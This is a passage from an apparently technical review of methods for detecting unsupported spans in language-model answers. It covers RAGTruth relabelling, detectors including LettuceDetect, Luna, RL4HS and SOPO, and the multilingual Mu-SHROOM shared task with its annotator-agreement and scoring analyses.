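| Pattern | Added spans | Source | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsupported generalisation | 1,367 | Turkey is the easiest place to enter Syria | Turkey is "a common route to Syria" for joining a terrorist group |
| Numeric or logical inconsistency | 900 | 100 people fell ill, of whom 95 were passengers and 5 were crew | "100 passengers and 5 crew" fell ill |
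| Inference stated as fact | 621 | a fraternity suing for defamation would have to establish damages | it "cannot demonstrate actual financial harm" |
| Prior knowledge | 286 | the plaintiff is "Joe Doe" | the plaintiff is "John Doe" |

The passenger count and the claim about the fraternity are plain errors that the original annotators should have caught. The Turkey example is more debatable, because many readers would accept "common route" as a fair inference from "easiest place to enter". Generalisations and inferences make up 56% of the additions, and how many of these count as errors depends on how much inference one allows. The relabelling probably corrects some oversights and applies a stricter standard, but the counts don't separate the two.

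Yu and colleagues report that an earlier relabelling, RAGTruth++, raised the number of spans in 408 question-answering and summary responses from 86 to 865. That is a tenfold increase, compared with about threefold for RAGTruth-Enhance. The two cover different mixes of tasks, so the rates aren't directly comparable, but the difference is large enough to make it hard to treat either count as the true number of errors.

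### How detectors' scores moved

LettuceDetect, the fine-tuned ModernBERT detector, has the clearest before-and-after comparison. The original scores below are those Kovács and Recski report for their larger model. Yu and colleagues don't specify which size they ran, but precision rises and recall falls relative to either model's original scores.

| Level | Labels | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
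| Response | original | 80.4 | 78.1 | 79.2 |
| Response | RAGTruth-Enhance | 90.7 | 54.5 | 68.1 |
| Characters | original | 64.9 | 54.0 | 58.9 |
| Characters | RAGTruth-Enhance | 72.7 | 29.4 | 41.9 |

About half of the responses that were false positives for LettuceDetect under the old labels count as faulty under the new ones. But LettuceDetect missed most of the newly labelled text. Yu and colleagues relabelled only the test set, and LettuceDetect was trained on the original training labels, so these misses don't show that fine-tuning is unsuited to finding such errors.

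Their own detector, RT4CHART, did better on the new labels, with an F1 of 84.5 on responses and 47.5 on characters. It prompts GPT-4o mini to split an answer into claims, check each claim against overlapping blocks of source sentences, and then check it again against the whole source. Its character recall is 58.6, but its character precision is only 39.9 because it tends to mark whole sentences.

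On these labels, a prompted system beats a fine-tuned one. However, the people who built the winning detector also made the labels, and a language model chose which cases they reviewed. Chen and colleagues tested how much labels written entirely by a language model can distort scores. Claude Sonnet 3.5, prompted with a few examples, had an F1 of 0.93 on such labels but only 0.69 on human labels for the same texts. A fine-tuned Mistral-7B had 0.71 on the model-written labels and 0.66 on the human ones. People made the final decisions for RAGTruth-Enhance, so any such bias should be much smaller there.

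The response-level scores also need a new baseline. Because nearly 60% of the responses are faulty, a detector that flagged every response would get an F1 of about 74. That is higher than the scores of LettuceDetect (68.1) and a commercial detector from Vectara (72.4). RT4CHART scores about ten points above this baseline.

### Were GPT-4's false alarms real errors?

Yu and colleagues did not rescore GPT-4-turbo with the new labels, so it is unclear how much of its low precision in 2024 came from annotators missing errors that it had found. The published figures put rough limits on how much the new labels could raise that precision.

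GPT-4-turbo's response-level scores imply that it flagged about 1,970 of the 2,700 test responses, including about 1,050 that had no label. If those 1,050 included all 676 responses newly labelled as faulty, its precision would rise from 47% to about 81%. It flagged three in five unlabelled responses, so if it had chosen them at random, it would still have caught about 400 of the 676, and its precision would be about 67%. If the new labels are right, some of its false alarms were very probably real errors, but the same would be true of a detector with no skill.

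GPT-4-turbo does worse on the character scores. It marked about 3.3 times as many characters as the annotators had. LettuceDetect's scores before and after the relabelling suggest that RAGTruth-Enhance roughly doubled the number of characters labelled as unsupported. Even if GPT-4-turbo had marked every newly labelled character, its precision would only reach about 50%. Missing labels could explain much of its low score, but the source would still support around half of the text it marked.

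A similar approach still located spans poorly on RAGTruth++, which has fuller labels. When GPT-4o mini predicted the spans with a single prompt, its response-level F1 was 72.7, but its character F1 was only 8.1. Checking the answer claim by claim, with the same model and labels, raised these scores to 77.6 and 40.4.

A newer model also did better on the original labels. Chen and colleagues prompted Claude Sonnet 3.5 to judge whole responses in the question-answering test set, and it had a precision of 48.2% and a recall of 85.6%. GPT-4-turbo had 33.2% and 90.6%, which means it raised about two false alarms for each labelled error it found, compared with about one for Claude. Claude may have missed some real but unlabelled errors, so this doesn't prove that GPT-4-turbo's extra flags were wrong. It does show that the measured precision depended on the model and prompt as well as on the labels.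 The fine-tuned Mistral-7B still led on that test, with an F1 of 67.1 to Claude's 61.7, a much smaller gap than the one between fine-tuned Llama and GPT-4-turbo.

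## Detectors trained on RAGTruth: token classifiers, tuned generators and reasoning models

Despite its missing labels, RAGTruth has become the usual dataset for training and testing span detectors, partly because there are few alternatives. *CORTEX* (2026), a paper on finding unsupported tokens from a model's internal activity, describes it as the only public retrieval benchmark that its authors know of with human labels fine enough for that purpose. Most of the detectors in this section use the same 15,090 training responses and 2,700 test responses, so their results are easier to compare than most in this field. Some comparisons still depend on how a score was averaged or what a prompt left out.

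### LettuceDetect

Kovács and Recski's token classifier, LettuceDetect, reads the source, question and answer as one sequence and gives each answer token a probability of being unsupported. The sequence can hold up to 4,096 tokens, so even the longest RAGTruth example, at 2,632 tokens, fits in full. The training loss excludes the source and question tokens because they have no labels. If they were all counted as "supported", most of the loss would come from tokens that the detector never has to classify.

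One training example is an answer about quartiles, the values that divide a set of data into four equal parts. According to the source, the third quartile separates the lowest 75% of the data from the highest 25%. The answer says it splits the "highest 75%", and the human label marks those two words. The encoder can learn to flag them because it reads the source and the answer together. The answer also wrongly calls the median the middle value of the lower half of the data, but the printed label doesn't cover this mistake, so training would penalise the encoder for flagging it.

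Kovács and Recski trained two sizes on a single GPU, going through the data six times. The table compares them with three other detectors:

| Detector | Type | Parameters | Character F1 | Response-level F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Luna | encoder | 440 million | not reported | 65.4 |
| LettuceDetect, base | encoder | 150 million | 55.4 | 76.1 |
| LettuceDetect, large | encoder | 396 million | 58.9 | 79.2 |
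| Llama-2-13B, fine-tuned | decoder-only | 13 billion | 52.7 | 78.7 |
| RAG-HAT | decoder-only | 8 billion | not reported | 83.9 |

The larger LettuceDetect has about a thirtieth of the parameters of the fine-tuned Llama-2-13B, but it did about as well at deciding whether a response had an error and better at locating the error. The RAGTruth release didn't include code for the character scores, so Kovács and Recski had to write their own, and a small part of the six-point lead in locating errors could come from differences in scoring.

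RAG-HAT, a 2024 system by Song and colleagues, is a fine-tuned Llama-3-8B that writes a description of each error along with its labels. It scores almost five points higher than LettuceDetect on whole responses, but its base model is about 20 times as large as LettuceDetect's, so the descriptions alone may not explain the difference.

### Luna

Luna is older than LettuceDetect, and Belyi, Friel and colleagues (2024) didn't train it on RAGTruth. They collected questions from fields such as finance, law and medicine, had GPT-3.5 and Claude 3 Haiku answer them, and had GPT-4-turbo label each sentence of the answers as supported or not. They then trained DeBERTa, a relative of BERT, on those labels. A sentence with one wrong word counted as wholly unsupported, so Luna had little chance to learn exactly where unsupported spans start and end.

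Its treatment of long sources is more interesting. The program cuts the source into windows and pairs each window with the full question and answer. Suppose one window contains the bridge's opening date and another contains the number of rail lines. Each window supports only part of a correct answer, and a detector that judged the whole answer against each window would reject it every time. Luna instead scores every answer token in every window and keeps the token's highest score:

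support for token j = max over windows i of p(i, j)

support for the response = min over tokens j of the support for token j

A single token that no window supports is then enough to make the response count as faulty.

Luna's response-level F1 of 65.4 beat the 63.4 of a prompted GPT-4-turbo, but a detector that flagged every restaurant text in the test set and nothing else would score 62.8. On the restaurant texts alone, Luna scored 75.9, below the 78.3 from flagging all of them. It did much better than flagging everything on questions (51.3 against 30.2) and summaries (52.5 against 37.0). This fits Luna's training, which included no restaurant data.

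### Matching the answer to the source

LettuceDetect marks a span but does not show which part of the source it conflicts with. In *Hallucination Span Detection with Input-Side Evidence Alignment*, Yamada and Arase (2026) try to identify both the span and the conflicting part of the source. They reason that a reader who has the source could guess a hidden word of the answer if the source supports it.

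To check a word, Yamada and Arase's program replaces it with a placeholder and gives the answer and the source to a ModernBERT encoder. It takes as evidence the source token whose embedding is most similar to the placeholder's, and flags the word if that similarity is below 0.68. Yamada and Arase trained the encoder on RAGTruth's questions and summaries to raise the similarity for supported spans and lower it for unsupported ones. The training didn't need labels showing which source words matched which answer words.

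| Detector | Questions: precision | Questions: recall | Questions: F1 | Summaries: precision | Summaries: recall | Summaries: F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evidence alignment | 40.9 | 82.7 | 54.8 | 42.8 | 38.0 | 40.3 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, fine-tuned | 45.0 | 35.6 | 39.8 | 64.1 | 37.9 | 47.6 |
| LettuceDetect, large | 66.9 | 62.1 | 64.4 | 60.2 | 35.5 | 44.6 |

The new method beat the fine-tuned Llama by 15 points on questions and lost by seven on summaries. The win on questions is probably due in large part to a weak baseline, because the older Llama-2-13B that Niu and colleagues fine-tuned had scored 58.2 on the same task. LettuceDetect, which uses the same encoder in a simpler way, had a higher F1 on both tasks.

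In answers to questions, the method found about 88% of the characters in evident baseless information but only 14% of those in evident conflicts. Yamada and Arase explain that a conflicting word tends to have very similar text in the source, which raises its score. This is hard to avoid because the method hides the word and compares only its surroundings. In the bridge answer, hiding "four" leaves "carries … rail lines", which closely matches the text around "two" in the source, so the program accepts "four". It never compares "four" with "two", and a hidden "two" would have received the same score. Adding that comparison seems a natural next step.

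The matches are fairly useful. One of the researchers checked 588 supported words and found that the best match was the exact evidence for 32% of them and appeared in a relevant sentence for another 45%. An independent rater would have made this result more convincing.

### Sampling many reasoned answers

A token classifier labels each token directly, whereas a reasoning model writes out intermediate steps before it answers. Writing out these steps has helped a great deal in mathematics and programming. *Learning to Reason for Hallucination Span Detection* (Su, Hu and colleagues, 2026) tested whether it also helps models find unsupported spans.

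One experiment tested whether step-by-step reasoning helps two small Alibaba models, Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3-8B, list the unsupported spans in RAGTruth responses. Each model answered both directly and after reasoning. With one attempt per response, reasoning did not help Qwen2.5-7B and helped Qwen3-8B only a little. When the models made up to 100 attempts and only the one that best matched the human labels was scored, the advantage of reasoning grew with the number of attempts.

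Su and colleagues conclude that the models can often reason their way to a good answer, but not reliably, and that training might make good answers more common. The experiment supports this only loosely. Choosing the best of 100 attempts requires the gold labels and favours any method that makes the attempts more varied, even if the reasoning is poor. A better test is whether training on these attempts works.

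### A reward that favours an empty list

The RL4HS system uses reinforcement learning, in which a model tries a task and training makes its higher-scoring attempts more likely. For each response it checks, the model writes 16 replies, each with reasoning and a list of spans. A reply's reward is its character F1 against the human labels. If the response has no errors, an empty list gets a reward of 1 and any other list gets 0.

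The training method, called group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), doesn't use the reward directly. It compares each reply with the others in its group:

advantage = (reward − group mean) / group standard deviation

Training makes replies with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. Su and colleagues noticed that empty lists received higher advantages on average than lists with spans in them. An empty list easily earns a full score on an error-free response. On a faulty response, the model has to find the right words, and it often scores close to zero even when it lists spans.

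A made-up example with two responses and four detector replies to each shows the effect. The first response has no errors. Two replies correctly mark nothing, and the other two wrongly mark something. The second response has errors. One reply marks nothing, two mark the wrong words, and one gives a partly correct list and earns 0.64.

| Response | Reply | Reward | Advantage | Advantage after correction |
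|---|---|---|---|---|
| No errors | empty list (2 replies) | 1 | +1 | +0.5 |
| No errors | marks something (2 replies) | 0 | −1 | −0.5 |
| Has errors | empty list | 0 | −0.58 | −0.58 |
| Has errors | marks the wrong words (2 replies) | 0 | −0.58 | −0.58 |
| Has errors | partly correct list | 0.64 | +1.73 | +1.73 |

Across both groups, the empty lists have an average advantage of +0.47 and the lists with spans have an average of −0.28, so training tends to push the model toward marking nothing. In the real training runs, precision stayed high while recall gradually fell.

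Reducing the reward for a correct empty list wouldn't help. If it were 0.5 instead of 1, the group's standard deviation would also halve, and the advantages would still be +1 and −1. Su and colleagues therefore halve the advantages for error-free responses after dividing by the standard deviation, a method they call class-aware policy optimisation. In the example, this brings the two averages to +0.14 and −0.08, a much smaller bias.

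For the 7-billion-parameter model, the correction raised average recall from 47.3 to 51.2 and lowered precision from 64.9 to 62.9, so F1 rose from 54.2 to 55.9. Nearly all of the gain came from restaurant texts, where F1 rose from 56.3 to 60.4. Summaries didn't improve, and the F1 gain of 1.4 on questions is well within that score's reported standard deviation of 4.4.

### Scores by task

These are the character F1 scores for RL4HS, for the same Qwen2.5 models after supervised fine-tuning to write the list without reasoning, and for all the prompted models that reasoned before answering in Su and colleagues' comparison, except the untrained Qwen2.5 models. LettuceDetect wasn't in that comparison, but its published scores use the same measure.

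| Detector | How it was adapted | Summaries | Questions | Restaurant texts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RL4HS-14B | reinforcement learning | 57.6 | 54.8 | 62.6 |
| RL4HS-7B | reinforcement learning | 50.9 | 56.4 | 60.4 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | supervised fine-tuning | 52.7 | 53.9 | 59.6 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | supervised fine-tuning | 44.1 | 51.3 | 54.8 |
| LettuceDetect, large | supervised fine-tuning | 44.6 | 64.4 | 60.0 |
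| o3 | prompt | 48.5 | 49.9 | 55.2 |
| GPT-5 | prompt | 36.5 | 44.4 | 45.7 |
| GPT-5-mini | prompt | 43.9 | 47.2 | 42.5 |
| GPT-4o-mini | prompt | 38.4 | 27.3 | 33.7 |
| Qwen3-14B | prompt | 35.8 | 30.6 | 34.8 |
| Qwen3-8B | prompt | 34.7 | 30.5 | 20.3 |
| QwQ-32B | prompt | 19.4 | 12.9 | 13.5 |

RL4HS beat supervised fine-tuning by five to seven points on each task at 7 billion parameters and by one to five points at 14 billion. The untrained Qwen2.5 models, with or without reasoning, scored below 33 on every task.

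Su and colleagues attribute the improvement to the learned reasoning, but their two training methods also have different objectives. Reinforcement learning optimises the F1 score itself, while supervised fine-tuning teaches a model to copy the gold list word by word. Training a model by reinforcement learning to write the list without reasoning would separate the effect of the reasoning from that of the objective.

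Their main worked example also suggests that the reasoning isn't very important. The trained model correctly marks "catering services" in a text written from a restaurant's data, which don't mention catering. But its reasoning mostly repeats that the phrase "seems inconsistent" and suggests that it may be a typing error. It never gives the actual reason, that the data have no such entry.

RL4HS-14B scores 58.3 on a simple average of the three tasks, and LettuceDetect scores 56.4. Pooling the characters from all the tasks, as Niu and colleagues did, puts LettuceDetect slightly ahead, at 58.9 to 58.3. LettuceDetect is an encoder with about 3% as many parameters, but its overall score is close to that of RL4HS-14B by either method. It does much better on questions and much worse on summaries, where it finds only about a third of the unsupported text.

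Su and colleagues also trained a 7-billion-parameter version on two tasks and tested it on the third. It beat GPT-4o-mini but was only competitive with GPT-5 and GPT-5-mini, whereas RL4HS-7B, trained on all three tasks, easily beat both. Training therefore loses some of its advantage on an unfamiliar task, even when the same annotators labelled it under the same rules.

### Hints during training

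*SOPO* (Dong, Bai and colleagues, 2026) addresses a different weakness of this kind of training. If every reply to a difficult response gets a reward of zero, the advantages are all zero too, and the model learns nothing from that response.

An 80-billion-parameter Qwen model, which is given the correct answer, acts as a teacher for the 4-billion-parameter student during training but not at test time. When the student does badly, the teacher sometimes points out the first faulty step in its reasoning and asks a leading question, under instructions not to reveal the answer. The student then tries again, up to a total of six attempts. Its reward is the average score of its attempts, reduced by 20% for each extra attempt. For example, scores of 0.6 and 0.7 on two attempts average 0.65, which the penalty reduces to 0.52. This gives the student an incentive to get the answer right the first time.

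The resulting model reached a pooled character F1 of 63.3, about four points above LettuceDetect, and a response-level F1 of 84.8. Its character F1 was 55.7 on summaries, 63.9 on questions and 66.0 on restaurant texts. It is the first reasoning model here to come close to LettuceDetect on questions while clearly beating it on the other two tasks.

Dong and colleagues also trained the same student with simpler methods, which helps to show where the improvement came from:

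| Training of the 4-billion-parameter student | Character F1 | Response-level F1 |
|---|---|---|
| None, prompt only | 43.6 | not reported |
| Supervised fine-tuning on reasoned examples | 58.7 | 84.7 |
| The same, then GRPO | 60.2 | 84.0 |
| The same, then class-aware optimisation | 60.4 | 83.9 |
| The same, then the teacher's hints | 63.3 | 84.8 |

Most of the gain came from supervised fine-tuning on about 5,000 responses. Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote several reasoned answers for each response, and Dong and colleagues kept the best. Reinforcement learning then helped the model locate errors more accurately but hardly changed how often it recognised a faulty response. The class-aware correction made almost no difference in this setting. The student had already learned from reasoned examples, so it may have been less likely to return an empty list.

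Over ten test runs of each trained model, the version with hints still scored 3.6 points higher than class-aware optimisation, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 5.8. Dong and colleagues selected the runs by their scores and trained each version only once, so the interval doesn't show how much the result would vary with repeated training.

They also call the class-aware correction mathematically unsound, because the scaled advantages in a group may no longer average to zero. This would be a problem if replies to the same response had different scaling factors. But in Su and colleagues' description, the factor seems to depend on whether the response has errors, so it is the same for the whole group and the average stays at zero.

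### What the prompts left out

With all tasks pooled, prompted o3 has an F1 of 51.8 and prompted GPT-5 has 42.9, both much higher than GPT-4-turbo's 28.3 in the original RAGTruth comparison. But GPT-5 still marked too much. It found 71% of the unsupported characters, more than any trained detector here, but only 31% of the characters it marked were labeled unsupported. QwQ-32B marked almost nothing.

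Surprisingly, GPT-5 did worse than o3, an earlier OpenAI model. Even more surprisingly, the untrained 4-billion-parameter Qwen model in Dong and colleagues' table matched GPT-5. A test that ranks the models this way probably measures something other than their ability to check a text against a source.

The prompt is a likely cause. It asks the model to decide whether the text "contains hallucinations", to reason in steps and to list the spans, but it doesn't define a hallucination, give an example or ask for short spans. For restaurant texts, it also omits the rule that an empty field means "unknown", which Niu and colleagues had given to GPT-4-turbo. The trained models learned these conventions from thousands of labels, while the prompted models had to guess them.

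Missing labels may account for many of the false alarms as well. GPT-5 marked about 2.3 times as many characters as the annotators, and o3 about 1.4 times as many. Yu and colleagues' relabelling roughly doubled the amount of labelled text. If the newly labelled text overlapped as much as possible with what these models marked, GPT-5's precision would rise to about 74% and o3's to 100%. The real figures would be lower, but nobody has published them, so the low precision on the original labels is unreliable.

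These scores are also getting old. The most recent comparison here, Dong and colleagues' table from October 2026, includes no chat models released that year. Its proprietary models are still GPT-4o-mini, o3, GPT-5 and GPT-5-mini, with scores copied from Su and colleagues. The newest open models it adds are Qwen3 versions from 2025, and the best of these, a 30-billion-parameter reasoning model, scored 44.8. The table therefore shows that a small trained model can beat GPT-5 under a sparse prompt, but not how the strongest current models would do with a good one.

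### Training on a prompted model's labels

RAGHal combines the two approaches. ZaandaTeika's Hugging Face model page, *raghal-modernbert-large-en-v1*, describes a token classifier with the same ModernBERT encoder as the larger LettuceDetect model. It was trained on the same RAGTruth responses, but with automatic labels instead of human ones.

GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, first tagged the unsupported spans, then reviewed its tags under a stricter prompt that let it remove tags but not add them. For summaries, a separate model trained to judge whether one text follows from another also removed the tags from any span that the source implied. This left 14,633 labelled responses for training.

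| Scored on human labels | RAGHal | LettuceDetect, large |
|---|---|---|
| Character F1, summaries | 42.7 | 44.6 |
| Character F1, questions | 62.0 | 64.4 |
| Character F1, restaurant texts | 54.4 | 60.0 |
| Character F1, all tasks | 55.1 | 58.9 |
| Response-level F1, all tasks | 78.2 | 79.2 |

Replacing the human training labels lowered scores by less than four points for locating errors and one point for detecting them. The true drop is probably a little larger, because the page lists the human test set as the validation data, so ZaandaTeika seems to have used the test scores to choose when to stop training and which version to keep.

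The labels also relied on some human input. The prompt for questions included five human-labelled examples, and the prompt for restaurant texts contained rules matched to RAGTruth's, including one on empty fields. This may be why RAGHal scored above the prompted o3 and GPT-5, although all of its training labels came from a prompted model. An encoder can smooth out some of the random mistakes in its training labels, but it couldn't have learned RAGTruth's conventions from labels that didn't follow them. GPT-OSS-120B must therefore have applied those conventions fairly well once it had rules and examples. The page doesn't give GPT-OSS-120B's own score on the test set, which would show how much the encoder added.

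The labelling rules and the texts seem to matter more than who applies the labels. The same kind of encoder, trained on the model-labelled answers of Rykov and colleagues, scored only 23.6 on RAGTruth. Neither RAGHal nor LettuceDetect had trained on Rykov and colleagues' dataset, and on its English part RAGHal reached an IoU of 51.0, against 47.1 for LettuceDetect. A language model wrote the gold labels in that dataset, which may have favoured RAGHal because it was also trained on a language model's labels.

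For someone choosing between training and prompting, RAGHal suggests using a large model once to label a few thousand texts under carefully written rules, then training a small model on those labels for routine use. A modest set of human labels is still needed to write the rules and check the results.

### Cost and speed

Small encoders process the whole answer at once, so they are much faster than chat models, which write their replies token by token. Kovács and Recski report that LettuceDetect processes 30 to 60 examples a second on one GPU. Yamada and Arase's method loses much of this speed because it runs the encoder again for every token of the answer.

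Belyi and colleagues compared Luna with a chat model, GPT-3.5. On 4,000-token inputs, Luna took 0.23 seconds and GPT-3.5 took 2.5 seconds. They estimated that checking ten answers a second for a month would cost $1,750 with Luna on rented GPUs and about $59,600 with GPT-3.5 at 2024 prices.

That comparison assumes very heavy use. A rented GPU cost $700 a month even when idle, and a GPT-3.5 call cost about a quarter of a cent. At those prices, the chat model was cheaper for anyone checking fewer than about 10,000 answers a day. Prices have changed since, and reasoning models add the cost of the reasoning text they generate, so the break-even point will be different now.

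Trained reasoning models fall somewhere in between. Dong and colleagues' model writes an average of 751 tokens per response, compared with 1,250 for the version trained with plain GRPO, because its training penalised extra attempts. They report an average time of 0.25 seconds per response while handling 32 requests at once. That would be implausibly fast for a single request of this length, so it is probably the total time divided by the number of responses, or about four responses a second. If so, LettuceDetect is roughly ten times faster, though the hardware may differ. Training the reasoning model took 316 GPU-hours, plus the initial fine-tuning. It scores about four points higher on character F1 and writes an explanation for each verdict, though the explanation may not reflect how the model reached it.

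## Mu-SHROOM and PsiloQA: fourteen languages and several annotators per text

Mu-SHROOM, a 2025 dataset of model answers in 14 languages, keeps every annotator's labels for each text, so researchers can see how much of a detector's apparent error occurs where annotators also disagree. PsiloQA covers the same languages, but GPT-4o made all its labels. Testing a PsiloQA-trained detector on Mu-SHROOM's human labels gives some idea of whether the detector learned to check answers or to imitate GPT-4o.

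### What the annotators saw

Mu-SHROOM was a competition at SemEval, a yearly series of contests in language technology. The organisers, Vázquez, Mickus and colleagues, received 2,618 submissions from 43 teams (*SemEval-2025 Task 3*, 2025).

For each language, an organiser read Wikipedia pages and wrote one question per page, each with a definite answer such as a number or a name. A total of 38 open models answered the questions. For each question, the organiser then picked one answer that was fluent and relevant but seemed to contain an error. Ten languages have about 150 test answers and 50 validation answers each, and the other four have about 100 test answers each and no validation set.

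Few answers in Mu-SHROOM are free of errors, because the organisers looked for answers that had them. A detector that marks nothing gets credit only for error-free answers, and its scores show that Farsi, Finnish, French, Hindi and Italian have none. Czech has the most, at 13%. Mu-SHROOM is therefore of little use for measuring how often a detector flags a correct answer.

The annotators saw the question, the answer and the Wikipedia page. They were told to mark the fewest characters that would have to be edited or deleted to make the answer correct, and to favour content words over words like "the". They could check other Wikipedia pages but no other sources.

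This freedom can change the size of a span. If the page about the invented bridge doesn't mention its cost, an annotator has to mark the whole phrase "cost $4 million". But if the annotator finds another page that puts the cost at $3 million, marking the "4" is enough. The teams didn't get the reference page and had to find their own evidence.

### Hard and soft labels

Suppose three people annotate the bridge answer:

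| Annotator | Marked text | Characters |
|---|---|---|
| A | "cost $4 million", "four" | 19 |
| B | "$4 million", "four" | 14 |
| C | "$4 million", "four rail lines" | 25 |

The soft label of a character is the share of annotators who marked it. Here it is 1 for "$4 million" and "four", and one third for "cost" and "rail lines". The hard label includes only the characters that more than half of the annotators marked, here "$4 million" and "four".

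Vázquez and colleagues scored each system on character IoU against the hard labels and on ρ, the Spearman correlation between the soft labels and the probabilities the system assigns to the characters. Spearman correlation compares only the order of the values, so a system does well if it gives "four" a higher probability than "rail" and "rail" a higher one than "bridge", whatever the exact probabilities.

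The official ranking used IoU, with ρ to break ties. This let the team ATLANTIS win in Spanish with an IoU of 0.53 and a ρ of 0.01, the same ρ as a system that gives every character equal probability.

The organisers measured agreement among n annotators with another formula:

agreement = total characters marked by all annotators / (n × characters marked by at least one)

For the bridge answer, this is (19 + 14 + 25) / (3 × 30) = 0.64. The measure can't fall to zero. Three annotators who marked completely different text would still score 0.33, while 12 such annotators would score 0.08.

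In the table, "marking everything" is the IoU of a detector that marks every character. It equals the average share of the text that the hard labels cover.

| Language | Annotator agreement | Marking everything | Best team | Best team's IoU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Italian | 0.87 | 0.28 | UCSC | 0.79 |
| French | 0.81 | 0.45 | Deloitte | 0.65 |
| Catalan | 0.80 | 0.24 | UCSC | 0.72 |
| Hindi | 0.80 | 0.27 | CCNU | 0.75 |
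| Finnish | 0.79 | 0.49 | UCSC | 0.65 |
| Swedish | 0.78 | 0.54 | UCSC | 0.64 |
| Arabic | 0.76 | 0.36 | MSA | 0.67 |
| Farsi | 0.75 | 0.20 | AILS-NTUA | 0.71 |
| Basque | 0.74 | 0.37 | MSA | 0.61 |
| German | 0.72 | 0.35 | UCSC | 0.62 |
| Czech | 0.71 | 0.26 | AILS-NTUA | 0.54 |
| Chinese | 0.58 | 0.48 | YNU-HPCC | 0.55 |
| Spanish | 0.51 | 0.19 | ATLANTIS | 0.53 |
| English | 0.49 | 0.35 | iai_MSU | 0.65 |

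The three languages with the lowest agreement also had the most annotators. Most languages had three annotators, who usually marked every answer. Spanish test answers had six, Chinese answers up to six, and English answers up to 12. Agreement rose when Vázquez and colleagues recalculated it with fewer annotators, but not enough to explain the whole difference. The English and Chinese annotators were also the only ones who didn't get a briefing session, and most of them marked only about 20 answers each, so they had less chance to develop a shared way of marking.

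The Swedish and Chinese results look weaker next to the baseline of marking everything. Annotators marked more than half of the Swedish text, and the best team beat the baseline by only 0.11. In Chinese, the margin was 0.08, and only six teams beat the baseline.

### The leading systems

This table covers the language winners and SmurfCat, which came close in several languages. The averages use each team's best submission in each language.

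| Team | Method | Retrieved sources | Average IoU |
|---|---|---|---|
| UCSC | prompted chat models | yes | 0.63 |
| MSA | prompted chat models that vote | none described | 0.60 |
| AILS-NTUA | prompted chat models, after translation into English and Chinese | none described | 0.59 |
| SmurfCat | fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B, combined with uncertainty estimates | none described | 0.59 |
| CCNU | prompted chat models in several roles | yes | 0.57 |
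| Deloitte | trained token classifier | yes | 0.56 |
| iai_MSU | retrieval, self-revision, then a combination of outputs | yes | English only |
| ATLANTIS | prompted chat models and token classifiers | yes | four languages |
| YNU-HPCC | prompted chat models | yes | two languages |

Huang and colleagues, the UCSC team, raised GPT-4o-mini's IoU on the English test answers from 0.44 to 0.56 by giving it search results. They also improved their prompts with a program that proposed new instructions and worked examples, tested them on the labelled validation answers and used the results to guide its next proposals. This raised GPT-4o's average IoU over the 14 languages from 0.58 to 0.61. The system learned from human labels without any change to the model's weights, which makes the distinction between prompting and training less clear here.

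Several teams imitated a panel of annotators. Hikal, Nasreldin and Hamdi (2025), in *MSA at SemEval-2025 Task 3*, had one chat model extract the spans and three others vote on them. *CCNU at SemEval-2025 Task 3* (2025) describes several chat models that annotate in parallel, each with its own role and access to outside information. Huang and colleagues treated five systems as annotators and used the share of them that marked a character as that character's probability. In English, the combination had a ρ of 0.65, against 0.59 for their best single system, but a lower IoU than their best prompt.

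Trained models also did well in some languages. Deloitte's classifier won in French. In Chinese, Hailemariam, Maldonado Rodriguez and colleagues (*LCTeam at SemEval-2025 Task 3*) came second on IoU and first on ρ with a fine-tuned XLM-RoBERTa, a multilingual encoder. The organisers' baseline scored 0.03 in English. It used the same kind of encoder but read only the answer, with no source to check it against.

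Across all the submissions, Vázquez and colleagues found no clear difference in IoU between prompted systems and the rest, though the prompted ones had slightly lower ρ. Retrieval mattered much more. A submission that used it had a 70% chance of a higher IoU than one that didn't, but retrieval didn't guarantee a top score. The system in *NCL-UoR at SemEval-2025 Task 3* (Hong, Markchom and colleagues, 2025), for example, checked answers against outside knowledge and averaged 0.53.

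These comparisons are rough because teams classified their own systems and could submit many variants of one method. The 2,618 submissions are therefore far from independent, and the extremely small p-values in the analysis overstate the certainty of the results. Some classifications are also doubtful. The organisers' summary lists MSA under weakly supervised fine-tuning, while Hikal and colleagues describe it as using prompts and voting.

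Many of the rankings could easily have come out differently. When Vázquez and colleagues resampled the Arabic test answers, MSA stayed ahead of UCSC only 65% of the time. In English, iai_MSU kept its lead 97% of the time.

### How far people differ

The English test set has 154 answers with an average of 11 annotators each, enough to examine closely where people disagree. Belikova and Rykov compared the annotators' span sets two at a time. Among 6,280 pairs in which both annotators marked something but not exactly the same text, 22.3% were nested, meaning that both marked the same number of spans and one annotator's spans lay inside the other's. For example, one annotator might mark "$4 million" and another "cost $4 million". They agree about the error but not about how much text to mark.

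Such differences help explain why individual annotators score so poorly against the majority of the others. Belikova and Rykov repeated that test with the same annotations, but compared each annotator with the union of the others' marks, meaning every character that at least one of them chose. Exact-span F1 fell from 0.29 to 0.07 and IoU from 0.56 to 0.46.

To deal with nested spans, they propose a measure called Span Coverage F1:

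coverage precision = predicted spans that lie wholly inside a gold span / all predicted spans

coverage recall = gold spans that contain a whole predicted span / all gold spans

Span Coverage F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

In the bridge example, the original gold spans are "cost $4 million" and "four", and the detector marks "$4 million" and "four rail lines". The first prediction lies inside a gold span and the second doesn't, so precision is 0.5. One of the two gold spans contains a prediction, so recall is also 0.5, and F1 is 0.5. Exact-span F1 was zero for the same predictions.

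The argument for Span Coverage F1 is that annotators often mark a whole phrase when only part of it is wrong, even when told to mark the minimum. *Enoki* (2026), which also uses the measure, gives an example from Mu-SHROOM's English questions, about how far back collage goes. Only a very small part of the answer contradicts Wikipedia, but the gold span is much longer. A detector that marks only the wrong detail gets a low IoU but full credit for coverage.

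However, coverage ignores how much of the error a detector finds. Belikova and Rykov tested a prediction of one character inside each gold span:

| Score | Annotator against majority | Annotator against union | One character per gold span |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact-span F1 | 0.29 | 0.07 | 0.01 |
| Character F1 | 0.65 | 0.57 | 0.06 |
| Character IoU | 0.56 | 0.46 | 0.03 |
| Span Coverage F1 | 0.41 | 0.75 | 1.00 |

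The one-character prediction covers only 3.1% of the gold text but gets a perfect coverage score. Belikova and Rykov therefore recommend reporting an overlap score alongside the coverage score.

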